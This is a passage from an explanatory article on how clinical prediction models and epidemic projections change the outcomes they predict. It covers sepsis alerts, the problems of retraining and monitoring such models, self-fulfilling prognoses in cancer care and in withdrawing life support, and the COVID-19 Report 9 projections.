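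The expected figures account for such differences only as far as the models' inputs capture them. Comparing with the same months of 2023, which are already in the earlier period, would remove most of the seasonal difference. The researchers could also check patients whom a sepsis alert should hardly affect, such as those admitted for a planned joint replacement. If their stays had shortened by as much, the alert would be an unlikely cause.

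### Why an inaccurate alert can still help

The Michigan study and the Cleveland trial both appeared in 2021 and seemed to contradict each other. Relias Media asked both teams why in *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*. Singh noted that the Cleveland team's accuracy figures, in which the model missed only 10% of sepsis cases, probably included scores from after doctors had begun treatment, but he accepted the trial's main result. Tarabichi said that a validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas his trial tested whether a physician can do better with it.

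Both results can be true, because an alert can help without telling the doctor anything new. If a doctor suspects sepsis an hour after the patient arrives but the antibiotics take another two hours, an alert that reaches the pharmacist in between can shorten the wait. Kamran and colleagues' finding rules out a different benefit, identifying patients before doctors suspect sepsis, at least for version 1 at Michigan. An accuracy study can establish this if it counts only predictions made before the clinicians' first order.

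High accuracy doesn't guarantee faster treatment either. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, by Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, describes a hospital's own alert that may have been more accurate and timely than Epic's but did not speed up antibiotic orders. Finding this out requires a study of the alert's effects, and the result is specific to the model, staff and initial treatment speed. The Cleveland result is good evidence for sending version 1's alerts to a pharmacist in an emergency department where antibiotics take three hours. It is much weaker evidence for using version 2 on a hospital ward. Wong and colleagues, who found version 2 much more accurate, write that its effect on mortality still needs study.

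## Monitoring and retraining an alert that prevents what it predicts

If a sepsis alert protects patients, the model behind it becomes harder to maintain. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of organ failure, which is their true risk without treatment. The hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so all 100 trigger an alert. Doctors treat 80 of them, and treatment halves the risk. Organ failure then occurs in 16 of the 80 treated patients and 8 of the 20 untreated ones, or 24 in all.

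An analyst who compares 40% predicted with 24% observed will conclude that the model overestimates risk, and will probably retrain it. The new model gives the next 100 such patients a risk of 24%, which is below the threshold. No alert appears, so if the doctors rely on alerts, they treat nobody and 40 patients have organ failure. Retraining on those patients restores the 40% forecasts and the alerts. The hospital then alternates between 24 and 40 cases per 100 patients, an average of 32. If it had kept the first model, the figure would have stayed at 24.

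### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the first half of this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). The better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model appears to degrade. In the example, if the treatment had been useless, 40 patients would have had organ failure and the model would have looked perfectly calibrated. Lenert and his co-authors warned that refitting the model may not be the best response.

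Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a hospital keeps refitting anyway. They call this naive updating. For a given type of patient, each score then follows from the one before,

ρ_next = h(ρ),

where h(ρ) is the risk that remains after doctors have seen the score ρ and acted on it. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more treatment and that the response is smooth, without a cutoff. The curve h then slopes downwards and has exactly one point where the score matches the outcome.

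Suppose the share of patients whom doctors treat is twice the score, so they still treat 80% of patients at a score of 40%. Then h(ρ) = 0.4(1 − ρ), and successive scores are 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, settling at 28.6%. That score is calibrated and performatively stable. But doctors now treat only 57% of these patients, and 28.6 in every 100 have organ failure instead of 24. If the slope of h at the balance point is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually swing between two values, as the train loads did when passengers reacted strongly.

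Better statistics don't solve this. Liley and colleagues assume that every new score fits the latest data perfectly, and prove that a more accurate fitting method can perform worse once doctors are acting on scores. A hospital could therefore reject an improved model. Retraining can also build the wrong causes into a model. If a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors may take patients off it. A new score fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

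Scotland's health service has had to consider this with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when version 4 was ready to deploy, family doctors could already see version 3 scores and might have been acting on them.

### Simulated losses in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), estimated how much damage such feedback could do. They used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston, and simulated models that predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

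| What the hospital does | Effect on the models |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The second row is perhaps the most worrying. If doctors prevent kidney injuries, patients with early signs of kidney trouble die less often, and a new mortality model may learn that those signs are harmless. The new model's developers might not know that the first model exists.

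The simulation's results range widely partly because Vaid and colleagues varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. In the opening example, if doctors had treated 20 patients instead of 80, 36 would have had organ failure. The retrained model would then have predicted a 36% risk, which would still have triggered the alert. So retraining would do little damage at a hospital where staff ignore most alerts, though the alert wouldn't do much good there either. The simulation shows that the losses can be large, but a hospital that doesn't record how its staff respond can't tell which end of the range applies to it.

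Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). They advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital beforehand. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also asks health systems to track which patients a model's predictions have affected, because most of the proposed remedies depend on that record.

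### Recovering the untreated risk

The 24 cases in the example have at least two explanations. The untreated risk may be 40% and the treatment effective, in which case the hospital should keep the model. Or the untreated risk may be 24% and the treatment useless, in which case the hospital should correct the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model, because apparent errors may be a sign of success when they follow it closely. That helps, but doctors could also be closely following a model that overstates risk and giving treatment that does nothing.

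Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019) that a model behind an alert should predict a patient's risk without treatment. The simplest check is to look only at untreated patients. In the example, 8 of those 20 had organ failure, which is 40%, as predicted.

This works only because the doctors' choices in the example had nothing to do with how ill the patients were. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 patients have a 60% risk and the other 50 have a 20% risk. The model can't distinguish the two groups and gives everyone 40%, but doctors can see who looks worse. They treat all 50 of the sicker patients and 30 of the others. The 20 untreated patients all have a 20% risk, so 4 have organ failure. The model predicted 8, so it seems to double the true risk even though it is right on average across all 100 patients.

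A developer can instead include treatment in the model and use it to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. Lenert and his co-authors favoured modelling treatments and outcomes together, but Sperrin and colleagues reply that this alone is not enough. For example, among the same 100 patients, organ failure occurs in 18 of the 80 who are treated, or 22.5%, and in 20% of those who are not. The treatment halves everybody's risk but appears slightly harmful, because doctors gave it to the sicker patients. To correct for this, the developer needs to specify why doctors treat some patients and not others, and needs records of those reasons. Balcarcel and colleagues would ideally train such models on data from randomised trials, since ordinary records require strong assumptions about anything left unrecorded.

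Weighting uses the same information to make each untreated patient count for more. If patients of some type have an 80% chance of treatment, each one who goes untreated counts as five. In the original example, the 8 untreated cases then count as 40 among 100 patients, which is correct. But the method needs some untreated patients of every type, so it fails when doctors follow a good alert closely. If they treat 99 out of 100 patients of one type, the one left untreated counts as all 100, and the estimated risk is either 0% or 100%.

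The hospital can avoid guessing at doctors' reasons by withholding the alert from a few randomly chosen patients while still recording their scores, as in the silent arm of the Cleveland sepsis trial. Because the choice is random, these patients should resemble the others even in ways that the records miss. Liley and colleagues list such a hold-out group among their remedies, and the hospital can use it for both monitoring and retraining. Doctors may still treat these patients on their own suspicion, so their outcomes measure the risk under ordinary care without the alert, which can be lower than the untreated risk. The risk under ordinary care is arguably more useful for deciding whether the alert is worth having.

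A hold-out group also has to be large enough to detect drift. If 1,000 patients a year score about 40% and the hospital withholds the alert from 100 of them, the margin of error on their observed rate is about ten percentage points either way. A group of that size is large enough to distinguish 40% from 24%, but not to detect a drift of five points.

### When untreated patients are enough

In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions under which a hospital could still rely on untreated patients alone. Those conditions depend partly on the choice of measure.

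If we add to the original 100 patients another 900 whom the model correctly puts at 5% risk and whom nobody treats, 920 patients are untreated. We count an error whenever a patient above the 30% threshold stays well or one below it has organ failure. Among the untreated patients, the model makes about 57 errors, or 6.2%. If doctors then lose trust in the alert and treat only 20 of the high-risk patients, the model makes about 93 errors among 980 untreated patients, or 9.5%. The error rate has risen by half, although the model is exactly as good as before.

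A calibration curve, which shows how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk, doesn't have this problem. Untreated patients with a 40% score still have organ failure 40% of the time, however many of them there are. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, monitoring the overall error rate produced far too many false alarms when clinicians' trust changed, but monitoring outcomes at each level of risk did not.

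The curve is still wrong if doctors can see who is sicker, so the method needs one of two assumptions. The first, *conditional exchangeability*, is that patients with the same score have the same average untreated risk whether or not doctors treat them. This holds if doctors decide whom to treat from the score alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who share those facts as well as the score.

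The alternative is to assume *time-constant selection bias*, which means that doctors may know more than the model does, as long as this distorts the figures by the same amount throughout. Suppose untreated patients with a 40% score have always had organ failure 20% of the time, because doctors treat the sicker ones. If that rate rises to 30%, the underlying risk has risen by ten points. The hospital learns that something has changed, but not whether the model was right to begin with.

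Doctors who see a model failing may start to rely more on their own judgement, which would break the second assumption. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a shift at the moment the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely. A shift soon afterwards seems quite likely, but later shifts did less harm in their simulations.

### How the chart raises an alarm

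To detect a change, Feng and colleagues adapted the cumulative-sum chart, a 1954 method from industrial quality control. The hospital first uses a group of untreated patients to learn how often organ failure normally occurs at each score. For each later untreated patient, the chart adds the outcome (1 for organ failure, 0 otherwise) minus the expected risk to a running total. A patient with an expected risk of 40% adds 0.6 if organ failure occurs and subtracts 0.4 if it doesn't. While nothing has changed, these differences roughly cancel out.

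If the true risk rises to 60%, each patient adds 0.2 on average, so the total is about 10 after 50 patients. If the risk had not changed, chance would typically move the total about 3.5 above or below zero. Because nobody knows when a change might have begun, the chart adds up the differences from every possible starting point, keeps the largest total, and raises an alarm when that total crosses a limit. The full version also gives different weights to patients with different scores. To set the limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed, and finds a level that the total crosses in only a small share of complete monitoring periods, such as 10%.

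If one patient in five goes untreated, collecting 50 untreated patients requires 250 patients at that score. If doctors treat 99%, it requires 5,000. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients. Detection took longer the more clinicians trusted the model. At the highest level of trust, a chart based on weighting never detected the change, even though the researchers supplied the true probabilities of treatment.

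The researchers also applied their chart to past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart can't separate these causes, and the change in drug use may have violated the assumption that made the chart valid. The researchers had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The example is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence that it catches real failures promptly.

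In a second paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, with an early follow-up appointment as the treatment. They compared three tests, running each on data where clinicians chose freely who got an appointment and on data where the choice was partly random. Checking whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients detected problems faster than checking average accuracy. Partly randomising appointments sped up detection only when the model went wrong for patients who had them. When it went wrong for patients without appointments, randomising slowed detection because it left fewer patients in that group.

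Feng and colleagues judged the test for extreme predictions, with clinicians choosing freely, to be a reasonable option for this model. The test needs no hold-out group or estimate of the chance of treatment, but the records must contain whatever clinicians base their choices on. That may be plausible for a follow-up appointment but is much less so for sepsis, where a doctor may act on how the patient looks.

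### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

Withholding alerts gives the most trustworthy data, but it may harm some patients. In the example, if none of the 100 patients in the hold-out group received treatment, 16 more of them would have organ failure each year. If naive retraining stopped the alert for all 1,000 patients, there would be 160 extra cases. This comparison favours withholding only if the hospital would otherwise retrain naively. The hospital could instead keep the old model, though it might slowly go out of date.

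The objection to withholding an alert is weak while nobody knows whether it helps. Patients in the hold-out group get the care the hospital gave before it bought the software, and two of the three randomised sepsis trials described earlier found little or no benefit. The objection is stronger once a trial has shown a benefit. The Cleveland team stopped its trial early for this reason, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that randomised trials of prediction models can be unethical as well as slow and costly. A permanent hold-out group would keep denying some patients a proven benefit so that the alert stays accurate for later patients.

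A hospital can reduce the harm from withholding alerts by doing so only for a few months before a planned retraining, or only for patients close to the threshold, for whom the case for treatment is weakest. But data from patients with a predicted risk near 30% would not help much in estimating risk for those at 80%, so the hospital would still need one of the other methods for its sickest patients.

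### What regulators ask for

Regulators want developers to monitor medical AI but give little guidance on this problem. The good machine learning practice principles that the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada published in 2021 call for monitoring models in use and managing the risks of retraining. They don't specify that the outcomes to monitor should be those expected without treatment. A developer could follow them in good faith by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes and retraining when the two diverge, which is how the hospital in the example lost its alert. Four people who co-wrote both papers by Feng and colleagues work at the FDA, so scientists at the agency know the problem well, though the papers don't represent its official position.

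Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a fixed model that a hospital refits once a year.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that traditional rules for medical devices assume a product that doesn't change. They add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance. They want future rules to include periodic recalibration. Such a rule could oblige hospitals to switch off alerts that work, unless it specified recalibration to the risk patients would face without treatment.

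## Survival predictions used to withhold treatment

Sepsis alerts direct treatment to patients with a poor outlook, so a treatment that works makes the model look less accurate. Doctors can also do the opposite and reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients who are likely to do well. During a pandemic, they may give the last ventilators to patients with better prospects. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients expected to die soon. If the treatment would have helped the patients who go without it, more of them die, as the model predicted, and the model looks more accurate.

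### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it helps.

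In an invented example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of those with fast-growing tumours and 62% of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, 20% of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

The model gives only two scores, a lower one for fast tumours and a higher one for slow tumours. Its AUC is therefore the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score.

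| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors (slow, fast) | 62, 40 | 62, 20 |
| Deaths (slow, fast) | 38, 60 | 38, 80 |
| Share of survivors with slow tumours | 62/102 = 60.8% | 62/82 = 75.6% |
| Share of deaths with fast tumours | 60/98 = 61.2% | 80/118 = 67.8% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and survival in the fast group halves. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would report that the model works better in practice than in development.

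### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define both properties by comparing the old treatment policy, π₀, with the policy based on the model, π_f. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment:

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀).

This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it concerns how well the model ranks patients instead of whether the predicted outcome becomes more likely. A model is harmful for a group of patients x if their outcomes are worse under the new policy. When Y = 1 stands for a good outcome such as survival, that means

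p_f(Y = 1 | x) < p₀(Y = 1 | x).

They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that doctors now treat one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, a model that reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment hurts neither group's chances. It is also harmful if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that now goes without. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy before deployment, so even excellent results in a validation study don't protect against either outcome.

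Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved away from the other group's or towards them. Knowing which group changed is enough to tell harm from benefit:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
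| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the first row. The slow group's treatment did not change, so the AUC could rise only because the fast group did worse. An alert that prevents the outcome it predicts belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign.

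### Calibration before and after deployment

Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre. The model gave the fast group a 40% chance of survival, which was right while everyone received radiotherapy, but only 20% survived once the treatment stopped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed average outcomes.

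They conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions, which goes too far. If radiotherapy had not affected survival in the fast group, stopping it would have spared those patients its side effects, as the centre wanted, and the model would have been both calibrated and useful.

The theorem is consistent with the calibrated election forecasts described earlier, which can change the result. Those forecasts only have to match the outcomes that follow their own publication. The theorem concerns one fixed model that has to match outcomes both with and without its influence, which is possible only if it has no influence.

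When the centre retrains the model, an analyst who sees 20% survival where the model predicted 40% will probably conclude that it was too optimistic. The new model predicts 20% survival for the fast group, so the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy and 20% survive. This model is calibrated on current data, has an AUC of 0.72 and is performatively stable. Retraining a sepsis alert can make a hospital alternate between treating and not treating, but here it makes the harm permanent and removes the mismatch between predicted and actual survival, which was the only warning sign.

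### Do the results hold outside the simple case?

To see how large these effects could be, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment for more than 4,600 combinations of settings. They varied the size of the two groups, the difference in risk between them and the effect of treatment on each. The treatment's odds ratio was at most 2.5 in one group and at most 6.25 in the other. An odds ratio of 2.5 raises a 38% chance of the outcome to 60%. Some models were harmful even though their AUC rose after deployment, in some cases by more than 0.1. This happened without extreme treatment effects, and even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. It also happened when the calculations included only treatments that help on average, as approved treatments usually do.

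These calculations all assume two groups and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so their results may not hold in other cases. Adding a third group can make the table wrong. Suppose a hospital has treated 100 patients with a poor prognosis, 100 with a middling one and 20 with a good one, and that 30%, 50% and 60% of them survive. It then treats only the 20 with a good prognosis. Survival stays at 30% in the first group, for whom the treatment was useless, but falls to 10% in the middle group. Forty more people die, and the AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.48 because the middle group now does worse than the group ranked below it. That drop would count as a benefit under the table's first row.

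The assumption about earlier treatment matters just as much. If doctors used to treat half of each group, a rule that favours patients with a good prognosis helps that group and harms the other, so the AUC rises whichever effect is larger. In most hospitals, doctors have treated some patients and not others, so the table will rarely apply as it stands.

Checking calibration can also miss harm to patients. Suppose 100 patients share a score of 40%, and the treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in half of them but lowers it to 20% in the other half. If the hospital starts withholding the treatment from all of them, ten more patients die in the first half and ten fewer in the second, so overall survival stays at 40% and the model stays calibrated.

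The general warning still holds despite these objections, since one realistic counterexample is enough to show that a good AUC doesn't make a model safe. But the table is much less dependable for detecting harm, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend it for new models. They prefer a cluster randomised trial, which gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

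### Withdrawing life support

Doctors in intensive care regularly act on such forecasts. A patient may remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors use brain scans and recordings of brain activity to judge the chance of recovery. If that chance seems very poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then almost always dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* accepts that this decision can be highly reasonable, but points out that nobody can learn from the mistake if the prognosis was wrong.

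Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, imagines two such patients, Avery and Blake, who both receive a poor prognosis and die after doctors withdraw life support. Avery would have died anyway, so the forecast changed only how Avery died, but Blake would have survived without severe disability. Mertens calls Avery's forecast operative and Blake's transformative, and argues that both are self-fulfilling. Under the definition used for the other cases here, only Blake's is, because it made death more likely. Mertens's practical point, that the hospital's records show both forecasts as correct, holds under either definition.

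The cancer centre could at least have compared survival with earlier years. A hospital that has always withdrawn life support from patients like Blake has no earlier years in which such patients stayed on it. Its doctors see these patients die and become more confident in the signs they relied on. A model trained on the same records will also predict death from those signs.

The possible error is very large. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, of whom 26% regained consciousness and left hospital alive. If everyone whose potential for recovery was uncertain had recovered, the figure would have been 86%. The true figure must be far closer to 26%, but we can't tell how close from the records alone.

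### Asking experts

To narrow the range, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review the 1,431 uncertain deaths. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors held back some treatments. Three or four experts discussed each case by video and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

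In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That figure makes the problem sound worse than the experts thought it was, because the threshold is low and a case counts even if only the most optimistic expert in the group reached it. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431 cases.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. When they reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told so, they typically gave them a better than even chance of recovery. This is some evidence against excessive pessimism, but the case histories ran up to discharge, which probably made recovery easier to recognise.

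### Comparing countries

Comparing patients with those in places where doctors rarely withdraw life support avoids relying on opinion. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after a cardiac arrest. They matched as many as they could to similar patients in South Korea and Italy who had stayed on life support. They defined a good outcome as being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

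European guidelines list findings that predict a poor outcome and require at least two for a firm prognosis. Of the 497 patients, 303 met that standard. None of their matches in Korea or Italy had a good outcome, nor did any of the 413 patients in those two groups with at least two of the findings. The true rate of good recovery for such patients is therefore probably below 1%. Among the matches, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy survived with severe disability, which withdrawal is partly meant to avoid.

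The results were very different for the remaining patients. Across all matched pairs, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian patients recovered well, compared with at most one patient whose doctors had withdrawn life support. Lagebrant and colleagues present these as the recovery rates for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but about half of the matched patients had two or more unfavourable findings, and none of those recovered. All 55 Korean recoveries must therefore have come from the other 148 patients, a rate of 37%, and the equivalent Italian rate is 46%.

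Those rates probably overstate how many of the patients who died could have recovered. When test results are inconclusive, doctors are likely to withdraw life support from the patients who look worst to them, and matching can't account for impressions that nobody recorded. A broader comparison by Lagebrant and colleagues also suggests the rates are too high. They estimate that about 88 of the 497 patients might have recovered, roughly 3% of everyone eligible in the two trials. Yet when they matched all eligible patients, whatever their doctors had decided, 31% to 32% had a good outcome both where doctors withdrew life support and where they rarely did. Differences in care between countries could hide a gap of a few points, but they found no sign of a larger one.

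*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results and left the hospital still unconscious. None made an unexpected late recovery. The hospital usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so the finding supports careful prognoses but has little bearing on hasty ones.

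### Recovery after brain injury

Waiting matters even more after a severe head injury. In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), the researcher Shawn Eagle says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until about two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw life support within three days. He also warns against basing that decision on IMPACT, a widely used model that estimates the risk of death or severe disability. Its developers designed it for planning clinical trials, and some patients it rated as high-risk later became independent.

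Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, matched 80 patients who died after life support was withdrawn to similar US patients who stayed on it. Of the 56 matches with known outcomes at six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors, about one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence. Some of the oldest and most severely injured patients had no match, so the potential recovery rate among everyone who died after withdrawal may be lower.

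A press release from UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, makes a much stronger claim about a later study of more than 500 patients. It suggests that over a third of critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if doctors had not withdrawn life support. But the result it cites covers only people who were still alive and fully dependent three months after their injury. More than a third of them were independent by two years. Many patients who died after withdrawal would not have lived for three months. The finding is a good reason not to treat dependence at three months as permanent, but it can't be applied directly to a decision made in the first week.

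### Limiting the bias in research

Researchers who study recovery have to decide how to count patients who died after withdrawal. Healy, Edlow and Bodien, in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, compared three methods on simulated brain-injury patients, of whom 27.5% would have had a good outcome if everyone had stayed on life support. The first method leaves out the patients who died after withdrawal, and the second counts them all as poor outcomes. The third gives extra weight to similar patients who stayed on life support, as in the weighting method for untreated patients described earlier. The estimated rates of good outcome were:

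| Whose life support doctors withdraw | Leave out | Count as poor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would have done poorly | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Patients with certain recorded features | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| The same, plus one unrecorded feature | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

The last row is the most realistic, and weighting comes closest there. But the unrecorded feature was only one of seven that affected recovery equally. If doctors' unrecorded impressions reflect something that affects recovery more than that, the error will be larger. Weighting is also not always the safer choice. If doctors' forecasts were perfect, as in the second row, counting every death as a poor outcome would be correct and weighting would be off by seven points.

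Withdrawing life support can also distort trials of new treatments. Suppose that, if kept on life support, 40% of patients would recover without a drug and 50% would recover with it. If doctors withdraw life support from a tenth of the patients who would have recovered in each arm, the recorded recovery rates will be 36% and 45%, and the measured benefit will shrink from ten percentage points to nine. If doctors know who received the drug and expect it to work, they may wait longer before withdrawing life support from those patients, which can make a useless drug look effective.

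In *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated many such trials, assuming that doctors withdrew life support from 2% to 20% of the patients who would have recovered. In a typical scenario, these withdrawals changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22% of the simulated trials. Nobody knows which percentage is realistic, and most trials don't publish the data needed to estimate it. Only 17 of the 69 recent brain-injury trials they reviewed reported how often doctors withdrew life support. In trials that recorded it, about two-thirds of deaths followed withdrawal.

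Trial designers can reduce the problem by controlling who makes a prognosis and when. In the trial that *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes, doctors must not withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment, which takes place at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. A physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the assessment and gives no recommendation about withdrawal. These rules should prevent the earliest mistakes and keep the two arms comparable. But the treating doctors can afterwards withdraw life support because of the prognosis, and if it was wrong, the patient's death will still appear to confirm it.

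## Epidemic projections that prompt the public to act

If people heed a warning about an epidemic, most of the predicted deaths never happen and the warning looks like a false alarm, whereas a patient's death after doctors withdraw life support appears to confirm their prognosis. Critics have treated the best-known projections of the COVID-19 pandemic as false alarms.

### What Report 9 projected

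Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. Imperial College London published the report on 16 March 2020. In the simulation, people infected one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of infections were fatal.

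Ferguson and colleagues projected that 81% of people would catch the virus if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers called this scenario unlikely because they expected many people to become more careful without being told to.

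They then compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s away from others. It would halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but patients would still need at least eight times as many critical-care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression would aim to make cases fall, by bringing the average number of people each case infects below one. In the British simulations below, distancing and school closures begin when critical-care units diagnose more than 100 new cases in a week, and stop when the number falls to 25:

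| Policy | Deaths over two years | Peak critical-care beds needed | Share of time with distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 | – |
| Isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 87,000 | 11,000 | 83% |
| Isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 19,000 | 2,000 | 88% |
| All four measures | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |

Britain could provide about 5,000 beds, so only the packages with closures would have kept demand within capacity. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but wrote that they had not considered its ethical or economic implications. They could use their model to show that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but not that preventing this justified the harms of suppression.

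### How governments and the public responded

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) write in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the report may have influenced scientific advisers, ministers and the public. On 9 March the British government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, was still offering ministers a range of measures. It discussed the Imperial results on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools. A graph in the report compared demand for critical-care beds with supply, and may have shown some SAGE members for the first time how large the gap was. The government abandoned mitigation on the day the report came out and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days.

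The report very probably influenced British policy, but the timing doesn't show how much. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policymakers in the preceding weeks. They had also just doubled their estimate of critical-care demand after seeing data from Italy and the UK, and ministers could follow the news from Italy too. Evidence about the United States is thinner. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020) lists a CNN story whose headline says US strategy shifted after the report.

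Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the direct effect of projections on the public more speculative. People in many places reduced their contacts before governments ordered them to, but they may have been reacting to rising case numbers rather than to projections.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if people or governments acted in a particular way. If Y is the number of deaths, x the public response and p the published figure, the two are related by

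P(Y | p) = Σₓ P(x | p) · P(Y | x, p).

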